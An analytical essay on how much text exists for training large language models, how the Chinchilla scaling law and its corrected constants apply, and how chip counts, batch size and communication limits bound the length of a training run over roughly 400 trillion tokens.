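Developers have increased their training sets about a hundredfold since GPT-3. The table's figures for 2022 models come from Wikipedia's *List of large language models*. Most of the 2024 figures come from Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, which quotes the developers' own reports, and the 2025 figures come from Clark's *Import AI 417* (2025). The 2026 figures come from developers' publications.

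| Model | Developer | Year | Training tokens (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 1.4 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 0.77 |
| DBRX | Databricks | 2024 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 2024 | 18 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen (largest figure by June 2025) | Alibaba | 2025 | 35 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 2026 | 12.5 |
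| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | 2026 | 17 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 2026 | 27 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | 2026 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

Some of these totals include more than web text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but doesn't give the share of each. It also names no datasets or licences, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens, but AI models generated more than 8 trillion of them, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, so at most 9 trillion came from people. The model page for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives 27 trillion tokens and no breakdown.

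Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The training text for *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean model, is 12.5 trillion tokens with the model's own tokenizer and more than 15 trillion with others. Two rows of the table could therefore differ by a fifth even if the amount of text is the same.

The most useful figure for how much human writing a company can gather is Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed text, which include web pages, books, news, academic papers and code (Microsoft AI, 2026). The company used no synthetic data in pre-training and tried to remove machine-written pages from what it collected. Its total is close to a third of the 100 trillion tokens of usable text in the indexed web, although some of Microsoft's text comes from books and code. In 2025 the start-up Essential AI released an open collection of 24 trillion tokens,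 so even a developer without its own crawler can get more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1.

Even DeepSeek V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens equal only about 6 per cent of the indexed web and 1 per cent of the whole web. Measured against the indexed web, no company has come close to training on the whole internet, but developers would discard most of the missing text.

### When training sets reach the stock

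Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would use the entire effective stock. They gave equal weight to two projections. The first started at 10 trillion tokens and extended the growth rate of training sets from 2010 to 2024, about 2.4-fold a year. The second projected how much computation developers could afford and calculated the compute-optimal amount of text for it, at 20 tokens per parameter. The two agree closely until around 2030, when limits on computation begin to slow the second. The median date is 2028, and Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

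The first version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, on the assumption that good training text was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and papers. Two later findings raised that estimate. Carefully filtered web text proved better for training than curated collections, which multiplied the estimate by five, and training on the same text more than once proved useful, which multiplied it by another two to five. The web had not grown much in the meantime. The forecast changed because researchers revised their view of which text was usable, and they could revise it again in either direction.

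So far, published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At the forecast rate of 2.4 times a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 58 trillion in 2026, but the largest figure in the table for that year is 33 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out about two years after Llama 3.1 and was trained on 2.1 times as many tokens, which is growth of 1.45 times a year. Alibaba had already reached 35 trillion tokens by mid-2025.

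This pushes the date back. Training sets that start at 33 trillion tokens and grow 2.4 times a year would reach 400 trillion in 2029. At 1.45 times a year, they would reach it in about 2033, just after the end of Epoch AI's interval. But a developer would run out of new text and have to repeat old text well before then, when training sets passed 100 trillion tokens. That would happen in late 2027 at the faster rate and around 2029 at the slower one.

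The forecast also had earlier dates for developers who overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal so that it takes less compute to run. The stock would run out in 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, and in 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about a factor of ten. Nothing published suggests that anyone used up the stock in 2025, so the factor-of-100 scenario looks wrong.

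This check has one large gap: OpenAI and Google did not disclose the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues had to infer about 13 trillion tokens from the estimated computation. If the companies with the most computation have privately kept to the old growth rate, their training sets would now be about twice the size of DeepSeek's, still short of the 100 trillion.

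### Blocked, disputed and machine-written pages

All these estimates assume that a developer may use any public page it can reach, but website owners increasingly object. They can list the crawlers they don't want in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore this file, though the larger AI companies say they respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked the sites in C4, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had completely closed off about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4 and 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the dataset.

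A loss of 5 per cent is trivial when the estimate itself is uncertain by a factor of 16. The 28 per cent matters more, because filters are most likely to keep pages from well-maintained sites. Blocking may therefore remove a larger share of the 100 trillion usable tokens than of the 510 trillion. But it works slowly, because a block stops new visits and does not by itself delete copies already in archives.

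Courts could take away text that developers have already collected. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, but that copyright law did not excuse it for keeping a library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In the same month as the ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also found for the developer, but only because the authors had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, and he suggested that better evidence could win such a case. These trial court rulings do not bind other courts, but for now they leave most public web text available in the United States and make obtaining books more expensive than downloading them. Developers can instead license text, as Microsoft did for part of its training set, although it does not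 disclose how much of the 30 trillion tokens it paid for.

Machine-written pages increase the amount of text on the web without adding human writing. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. Most of that goes to private users. If a tenth of it ended up on public pages, it would add less than 1 per cent to the indexed web each year. However, OpenAI is one company among many, and its output has probably grown.

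Developers remove such pages partly because a model trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human text, which is called model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as the reason for filtering out batch-generated and templated pages. *GLM-5* describes a similar rule for mathematics and science text. These filters are imperfect, and fluent machine-written text is much harder to recognise than a template. Developers can avoid most of it by using pages that crawlers saved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but to cover later events they have to separate human-written pages from machine-written ones.

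## How long a run over all that text would take

A training run takes longer with a larger model as well as with more text because, by the 6ND rule, computation grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. A company with 400 trillion tokens therefore still has to decide how large a model to train. A smaller model finishes training sooner but predicts text less accurately. A scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 can be used to estimate the difference in accuracy.

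### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, as in the 6ND rule. The other five letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because the next word is not always predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on limited text. More text doesn't reduce A/Nᵃ, so a small model keeps that part of its loss however long it trains.

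*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the original fit and provides the best available constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. These constants give the loss in nats per token, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, its limited size adds 0.050 nats to its loss and its limited text adds 0.132, for a total of 0.182. Chinchilla, after which the law is named, used about the same amount of computation but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size adds 0.081 and its text 0.075, for a total of 0.157. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent right and Gopher 60.0 per cent. DeepMind also changed the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so the comparison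 does not completely isolate the effects of size and text.

### Why size and text grow together

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of computation. Making the model 1 per cent larger then means training it on about 1 per cent less text. The extra parameters shrink A/Nᵃ by about 0.35 per cent, and the missing text increases B/Dᵇ by about 0.37 per cent. (These percentages are just the exponents a and b.) Gopher's loss from limited text was more than twice its loss from limited size, so the exchange would have made it worse, and the opposite exchange would have made it better. The loss is lowest when the gain and the cost cancel out:

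a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

Because a and b are nearly equal, the two losses are nearly equal at this point too, as they are for Chinchilla.

A developer with a larger computing budget has to keep the loss from limited model size in balance with the loss from limited text. Putting all the new computation into a larger model would reduce only the first. Both losses fall at about the same rate only if the model's size (N) and the amount of text (D) grow by about the same factor. Computation is proportional to N × D, so each should grow roughly with the square root of computation. With 100 times the computation, the best model is about ten times larger and trains on about ten times more text.

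This argument settles how parameters and tokens should grow, but the ratio between them depends on A and B, and comes out at about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also found the best model sizes without the formula. In one method, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine fixed computing budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew with computation to the power 0.49, very close to a square root.

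In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, before the rate had fallen. Those losses were higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, so training on less text looked less effective than it is.

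The 2022 paper also contained an error. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although its other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again and got about 20. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants even less accurate. Those constants imply that a compute-optimal model could match GPT-3's loss with a third of GPT-3's computation, but the corrected constants raise that to about 60 per cent.

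### Why developers use other ratios

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. The ratio doesn't count the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which is why many developers overtrain, using more tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla would match its loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 30 per cent more computation, but running the model would take half as much. The savings would offset the extra training computation once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users. That would take less than three weeks at the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI's models reportedly produced in 2024.

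The best ratio of tokens to parameters also varies with the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, on about 39 tokens per parameter, yet *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the model's size as approximately compute-optimal under scaling laws Meta fitted to its own data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite another study in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio.

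The Chinchilla law is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Hoffmann and colleagues studied dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A mixture of experts uses only some of them, so N could be either the total count or the active count. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 per active parameter but only about 21 per total parameter. The computation depends on the active count, but the model's quality depends on both counts in a way the law does not cover.

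Developers have kept reducing the share of parameters that a model uses at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 or 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters at a time. In DeepSeek's own tests, its base model performs as well as V4 Pro's, but DeepSeek also improved the training data, so the result isn't due to the design alone.

### The calculation for 400 trillion tokens

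One H100-equivalent running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The 400 trillion tokens are the effective stock of the indexed web, treated here as about four passes through 100 trillion tokens of good text.

Take first a model with 49 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro:

6 × 49 billion × 400 trillion = 1.18 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run would take 34 days on 100,000 chips, and a little over two days on 1.5 million, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known data centre.

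A compute-optimal dense model for the same text would have 400 trillion ÷ 20 = 20 trillion parameters:

6 × 20 trillion × 400 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 400 times as much. It would take the 1.5 million chips two and a half years, and finishing in four weeks would take about 50 million chips.

| Text (trillion tokens) | Model | FLOP | On 100,000 chips | On 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
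| 33 (DeepSeek V4 Pro's training text) | 49 billion active | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 4.5 hours |
| 100 (usable web text, one pass) | 49 billion active | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 400 (usable web text, four passes) | 49 billion active | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 34 days | 2.3 days |
| 3,100 (whole web, unfiltered) | 49 billion active | 9.1 × 10²⁶ | 264 days | 18 days |
| 100 | 5 trillion, dense | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 years | 58 days |
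| 400 | 20 trillion, dense | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | 38 years | 2.5 years |

A company could put the whole web through a model of ordinary size in under three weeks, if it could collect the text and use the largest data centre for nothing else. But the extra text may not improve the model much. A dense model with 49 billion parameters has a loss at least 0.092 nats above E because of its limited size, however much text it gets. Training on 33 trillion tokens adds another 0.024 because the text is limited. Training on 400 trillion lowers that second figure to about 0.010, a small gain for twelve times the computation. If the company used the same 1.18 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a dense model with a trillion parameters on only 20 trillion tokens, its total loss above E would be 0.061 instead of 0.102. A mixture of experts with 49 billion active parameters should do better than a dense model of that size, because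 it has many more parameters to store what it learns, but the law can't be used to calculate how much better.

A much larger mixture of experts might make good use of all the text within weeks. Suppose the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applied to total parameters instead of active ones. A model for 400 trillion tokens would then need 20 trillion total parameters. If it used the same share of them per token as V4 Pro, about 610 billion would be active, and training would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or four weeks on 1.5 million chips. This assumption about the ratio is speculative. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 Pro both trained on just over 20 tokens per total parameter, but that may be a coincidence, and the model would be more than twelve times the size of V4 Pro.

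The same calculation can also start from a deadline and give the amount of text a run could use. Four weeks on 1.5 million chips provides 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a dense model with 3.5 trillion parameters on 70 trillion tokens. This is more than twice as much text as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro and about 70 per cent of the usable text in the indexed web.

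All the figures for compute-optimal models extrapolate the law far beyond the data it was fitted to. A 20-trillion-parameter model would be 1,250 times larger than the largest in the original experiments, and over that range small errors in the exponents produce much larger errors in the estimates. With the corrected constants, the best ratio falls to about 14 tokens per parameter at 400 trillion tokens, which would raise the computation to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The uncorrected constants give a tenth of that, but the run would still take more than four months on the largest site. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that their method overestimates the best model size for large compute budgets. They fitted the law to runs that never repeated text, but a run on 400 trillion tokens would have to repeat some.

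*Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. Its errors were three to seven times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. An alternative formula in the paper did only slightly better in one test but cut the error by a factor of six in another. The estimate of two and a half years could therefore be several times too high or too low. The 34-day figure does not depend on the scaling law, because it is calculated for a model of a given size.

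### How many chips one site has

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 100,000 in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Growth may be slower in the next large step. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, whereas doubling every seven months from 1.5 million would give about 6 million.

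These are estimates from satellite images, permits and other public evidence, and they can change suddenly. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the figure for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 to 764,000. Epoch AI also gives two figures for the power that Colossus 2 draws, 1,246 megawatts on one page and 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

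A site's capacity is also an upper limit on what one training run can use there. Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 kilometres of one another as a single data centre, even if no network connects them. Companies also use the same chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents across all its data centres, so giving 1.5 million to one run would leave only about 200,000 for everything else.

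Fifty million chips are out of reach for now. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's total had passed 15 million by January 2026. Epoch AI found only about 2.5 million in 13 large American data centres. If the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 50 million in about three years. At the slower pace implied by the Hyperion estimate, that would take four to five years.

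### Runs whose length is known

A few developers have published enough about their runs to test the method.

| Model | Year | Chips | Days | Tokens (trillion) | FLOP | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (Meta) | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 21 | 1.4 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | up to 16,000 H100 | about 80 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 54 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 34% |
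| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | 2,048 B300 | 33 | 17 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 9% |

The figures for LLaMA 65B, including its utilisation, come from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). For Llama 3.1, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 80 days if all 16,000 chips ran throughout, or longer if Meta used fewer for part of the run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. The 33 days is Arcee AI's own figure, as reported by The Decoder. The last three utilisation figures follow from the 6ND rule and the chips' 16-bit peak speeds.

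All four runs took between three weeks and three months, although the computation varied by a factor of 70. Olmo 3's pre-training, at 47 days, also falls within that range. Meta used eight times as many chips for Llama 3.1 as for LLaMA 65B, and the chips were faster, so a run with 70 times the computation took only about four times as long.

DeepSeek-V3's reported training time provides a check on the 34-day estimate that doesn't depend on the chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens for a model with 37 billion active parameters. A model with 49 billion should need about 240,000 per trillion, or 95 million for 400 trillion tokens. With 100,000 chips, that takes 40 days, which is slightly longer than the estimate but close to it.

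Trinity Large fits much worse. Epoch AI's estimates treat a B300 as equal to about 2.5 H100s, so Arcee AI had roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would have taken a little over a week, but it took 33 days. One probable reason is that the model uses only 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so its chips do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Another is that the B300s were brand new. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* mentions recurring chip faults, early test versions of the training software that did not fully support the B300s, and later versions that ran more slowly on them. One software update during the run made it about 5 per cent faster.

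DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives no comparable figure for V4 Pro. At V3's speed per chip, the run would have taken about 160 days on V3's cluster, so the company probably used a larger or faster one. The report describes sudden jumps in the loss that forced the developers to go back to earlier saved versions of the model. Their remedy made training about 20 per cent slower while it was active, so they switched it on only after a jump.

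Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the number of chips, training days or tokens they use, so any run length is a guess. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's computation by 10,000 gives 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about two months on 1.5 million chips. This rough figure is probably too high, since GPT-3 was the largest model of its year and so likely above the trend.

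### Utilisation and number formats

The time a run takes is inversely proportional to utilisation. At LLaMA 65B's 49 per cent, training the 49-billion model on 400 trillion tokens with 100,000 chips would take 28 days. It would take 40 days at the 34 per cent of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, 68 days at GPT-3's 20 per cent, and about five months at Trinity Large's 9 per cent. With 1.5 million chips, the run at 9 per cent would take ten days, assuming that utilisation does not fall as the cluster grows. The compute-optimal dense model would take two years on that many chips, even at 49 per cent.

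Developers can also speed up training by using less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If utilisation stayed at 40 per cent of the higher peak, the times in the worked example would halve, from 34 days to 17 and from two and a half years to 15 months.

Developers may not get the full gain from 8-bit arithmetic, judging by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, but its chips averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, almost exactly the same as Meta's did for Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers. That was only 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. The model's mixture-of-experts design and the H800 chips' slower links may have offset the gain, and the same run would presumably have been even slower with 16-bit numbers.

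Storing a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers does not by itself make the arithmetic faster, because existing hardware multiplies a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could make the 4-bit-by-8-bit multiplication a third more efficient. The finished V4 models store their experts' parameters in 4 bits, but the base models use 8 bits throughout.

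## How far more chips can shorten a run

The run times for 400 trillion tokens assumed that doubling the number of chips halves the time. That is close to true for clusters of a few thousand chips, but it fails at some size because extra chips can only share the work within a training step, and each step needs the result of the one before.

### Steps and batches

In each step, the chips process a fixed number of tokens, called a batch. The backward pass produces a gradient, averaged over the batch, which the software uses to adjust the parameters before starting the next batch. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, which took about 94,000 steps. If the run lasted 14.8 days, each step took about 14 seconds.

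A company with more chips can shorten each step by spreading the batch over more of them, or it can reduce the number of steps by enlarging the batch. Enlarging the batch is easier on the hardware because each chip keeps the same amount of work, but it helps only up to a point. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains this limit in terms of noise. The gradient from a small batch depends heavily on which passages happen to be in it. Averaging over more text reduces this noise, so the software can safely adjust the model more in each step. Once the average hardly changes from one batch to the next, adding more text to the batch helps very little.

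The critical batch size, B_crit, marks the change between these two situations. For a given final loss, the trade-off follows two formulas:

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

B is the batch size, D_min is the fewest tokens that could reach that loss, and S_min is the fewest steps. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Suppose a company doubles both its chips and its batch size, so that each step takes as long as before. If the batch grows from a tenth of the critical size to a fifth, the number of steps falls by 45 per cent. If the batch is already at the critical size, doubling it reduces the steps by only 25 per cent and uses 50 per cent more tokens.

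The extra tokens matter more when text is scarce. In batches of the critical size, a model would learn only as much from 400 trillion tokens as it would from 200 trillion in much smaller batches. By the Chinchilla law with its corrected constants, the part of the loss due to limited text would rise from about 0.010 to 0.012 nats, a small increase for a much faster run.

### How large a batch can be

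McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, this is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared size of the average gradient. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2. It also rose during training, because the average gradient shrinks relative to the noise as the model improves.

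OpenAI used the noise scale when it trained GPT-3, but later measurements suggest that it can greatly underestimate the critical batch size for language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. For both models, this size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at a batch of around 17 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower.

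A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training. Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model, doubling the batch size twice, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 per cent fewer steps.

The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of text than on the size of the model. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) varied the two separately, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones when trained on the same amount of text, while training the same model on more text raised it. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in hundreds of runs at the chip maker Cerebras. It concluded that a small model trained on a lot of text can be the best choice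 for a developer who wants to finish training quickly, since its steps are quick and its batches can be large.

Bergsma and colleagues quote a formula fitted by Zhang's group, which puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for D tokens of text. This gives 5.7 million for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, somewhat above the batch OpenAI used, and about 170 million for 400 trillion. The second figure extrapolates to more than 10,000 times the text in the experiments behind the formula. The critical size could be much lower if it levels off, as it did within the OLMo runs. Zhang and colleagues also define the critical size differently, as the batch size at which a run needs 20 per cent more tokens, which is only about a fifth of B_crit in the formulas above.

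Recent experiments support batches of up to 100 million tokens, at least on smaller runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia researchers, compared three optimizers, the procedures that turn a gradient into adjustments. The usual one, AdamW, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a table and account for relations between its rows and columns. At very large batch sizes, AdamW needed more text to reach the same loss, while Muon and SOAP kept their efficiency up to 100 million tokens. The researchers first had to fix SOAP, because its standard version used out-of-date statistics about the gradient, which caused sudden jumps in the loss.

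The models in these tests had up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and trained on 1 trillion or 3 trillion tokens. Mixtures of experts should tolerate large batches relatively well, because each expert processes only part of the batch. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each expert about 3 million, roughly the size of GPT-3's whole batch. The parts of the model that every token passes through still get all 100 million, and the choice of optimizer matters most for those parts.

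With batches of 100 million tokens, a run over 400 trillion tokens takes 4 million steps. Finishing in four weeks, or 2.4 million seconds, leaves 0.6 seconds per step, compared with 14 seconds for GPT-3. If the batch has to stay at GPT-3's size, the run takes 125 million steps and each has to finish in 0.02 seconds.

### Dividing a step among more chips

A developer who cannot enlarge the batch further has to make each step faster. Large runs combine several ways of dividing the work among chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different parts of the batch and then average their gradients. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the arithmetic of a single layer and combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and expert parallelism distributes the experts in a mixture-of-experts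 model across chips.

Each method requires chips to exchange data and gives each chip smaller pieces of work. Small pieces are inefficient even inside one chip. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To stay busy, it has to use each number many times, which requires tables of roughly 900 by 900 numbers. With much smaller tables, it spends most of its time waiting for data.

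Pipelines also leave chips idle, since those with the last layers must wait for the first tokens to reach them. In a simple pipeline with p stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With 8 stages and 8 pieces, the chips are idle 47 per cent of the time, and with 64 pieces, 10 per cent. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time, but they also need more pieces than stages. This is another reason the batch size limits how many chips a run can use.

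*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) combined these costs in a simulation that searched for the best way to divide a run among any number of chips. For a dense model trained for three months on H100s, utilisation stayed above 80 per cent of the single-chip level up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In larger runs it fell below that level, mainly because the links between chips could not carry enough data. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need around six million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. For sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

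Beyond the threshold, adding chips still shortens the run, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the chips cuts the time by about 40 per cent instead of 50.

The last limit is latency, the delay before a result arrives however fast the link is. Each multiplication of two tables is assumed to take 9 microseconds, including the exchange between chips. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs four such multiplications per block, one after another, so a step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds, no matter how many chips are used. At this limit, the largest dense run that could finish in three months is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a thousand times the size at which utilisation begins to fall.

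For 400 trillion tokens, the floor of 3.6 milliseconds gives these times:

| Batch (million tokens) | Steps (million) | Time per step in a four-week run | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (GPT-3) | 125 | 0.02 seconds | 5 days |
| 17 (OLMo plateau) | 24 | 0.1 seconds | 1 day |
| 100 (Muon and SOAP tests) | 4 | 0.6 seconds | 4 hours |
| 170 (extrapolated formula) | 2.4 | 1 second | 2.4 hours |

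Latency alone therefore doesn't prevent a four-week run, even with GPT-3's batch size. Larger models usually have more layers, which raises the minimum time per step. A rule of thumb in the paper gives about 340 blocks for a 20-trillion-parameter model, for a minimum of 12 milliseconds per step. That still fits within the 20 milliseconds available at GPT-3's batch size.

In a simplified version of the model, the largest efficient training run grows with the square of the time allowed, because a longer run permits both a larger AI model and more text. Cutting the time from three months to four weeks therefore shrinks the largest efficient run about tenfold, to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known data centre could do 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four weeks, just below the point where each added chip starts to contribute less.

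Training the compute-optimal dense model on 400 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well above that threshold. By the same formula, the shortest efficient run would take about 140 days, however many chips the company had, assuming a batch of about 4 million tokens. The shortest efficient time is inversely proportional to batch size, so with batches of 100 million tokens it would be less than a week. The main uncertainty is whether such a large dense model could train well on batches of that size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation was also sensitive to batch size. When they used a more optimistic rule for it, the three-month threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

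They describe their simplified estimates as good only to within a factor of ten or a hundred in computation, which means a factor of three to ten in time. They also favour large runs by assuming that chips never fail and always run at constant speed, and their simulation ignores part of the work of attention. Links with a tenth of the delay would raise the threshold for dense models only to 10²⁹ FLOP, and joining all the chips with the fast links now used within a single machine would raise it to 4 × 10²⁹, but both improvements together would raise it to 5 × 10³¹. At that size the limit would be money, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

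### Speeds reached in 2026

Mixtures of experts do less arithmetic per token than dense models but need more communication between chips. The experts are on different chips, so at every mixture-of-experts layer each token has to be sent to its experts and the results sent back, in both the forward and the backward pass. The next layer cannot start until the results arrive. Nvidia says that when the chips can no longer do other work during these exchanges, adding more chips stops increasing the speed. The simulation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph probably understates this problem, because it sends each token to only one expert, whereas the mixtures in the SOAP and Muon tests used six or eight.

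Nvidia's GB300 system links 72 chips in one rack, so most of the traffic between experts can stay on the fast connections inside it. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's design, Nvidia reports 1.65 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip with 256 chips, nearly five times the average for DeepSeek's own chips. With 1,024 chips, each chip ran at 98.5 per cent of that speed. At this rate, 1,024 GB300s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pre-training in a little over three weeks, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek took on twice as many chips.

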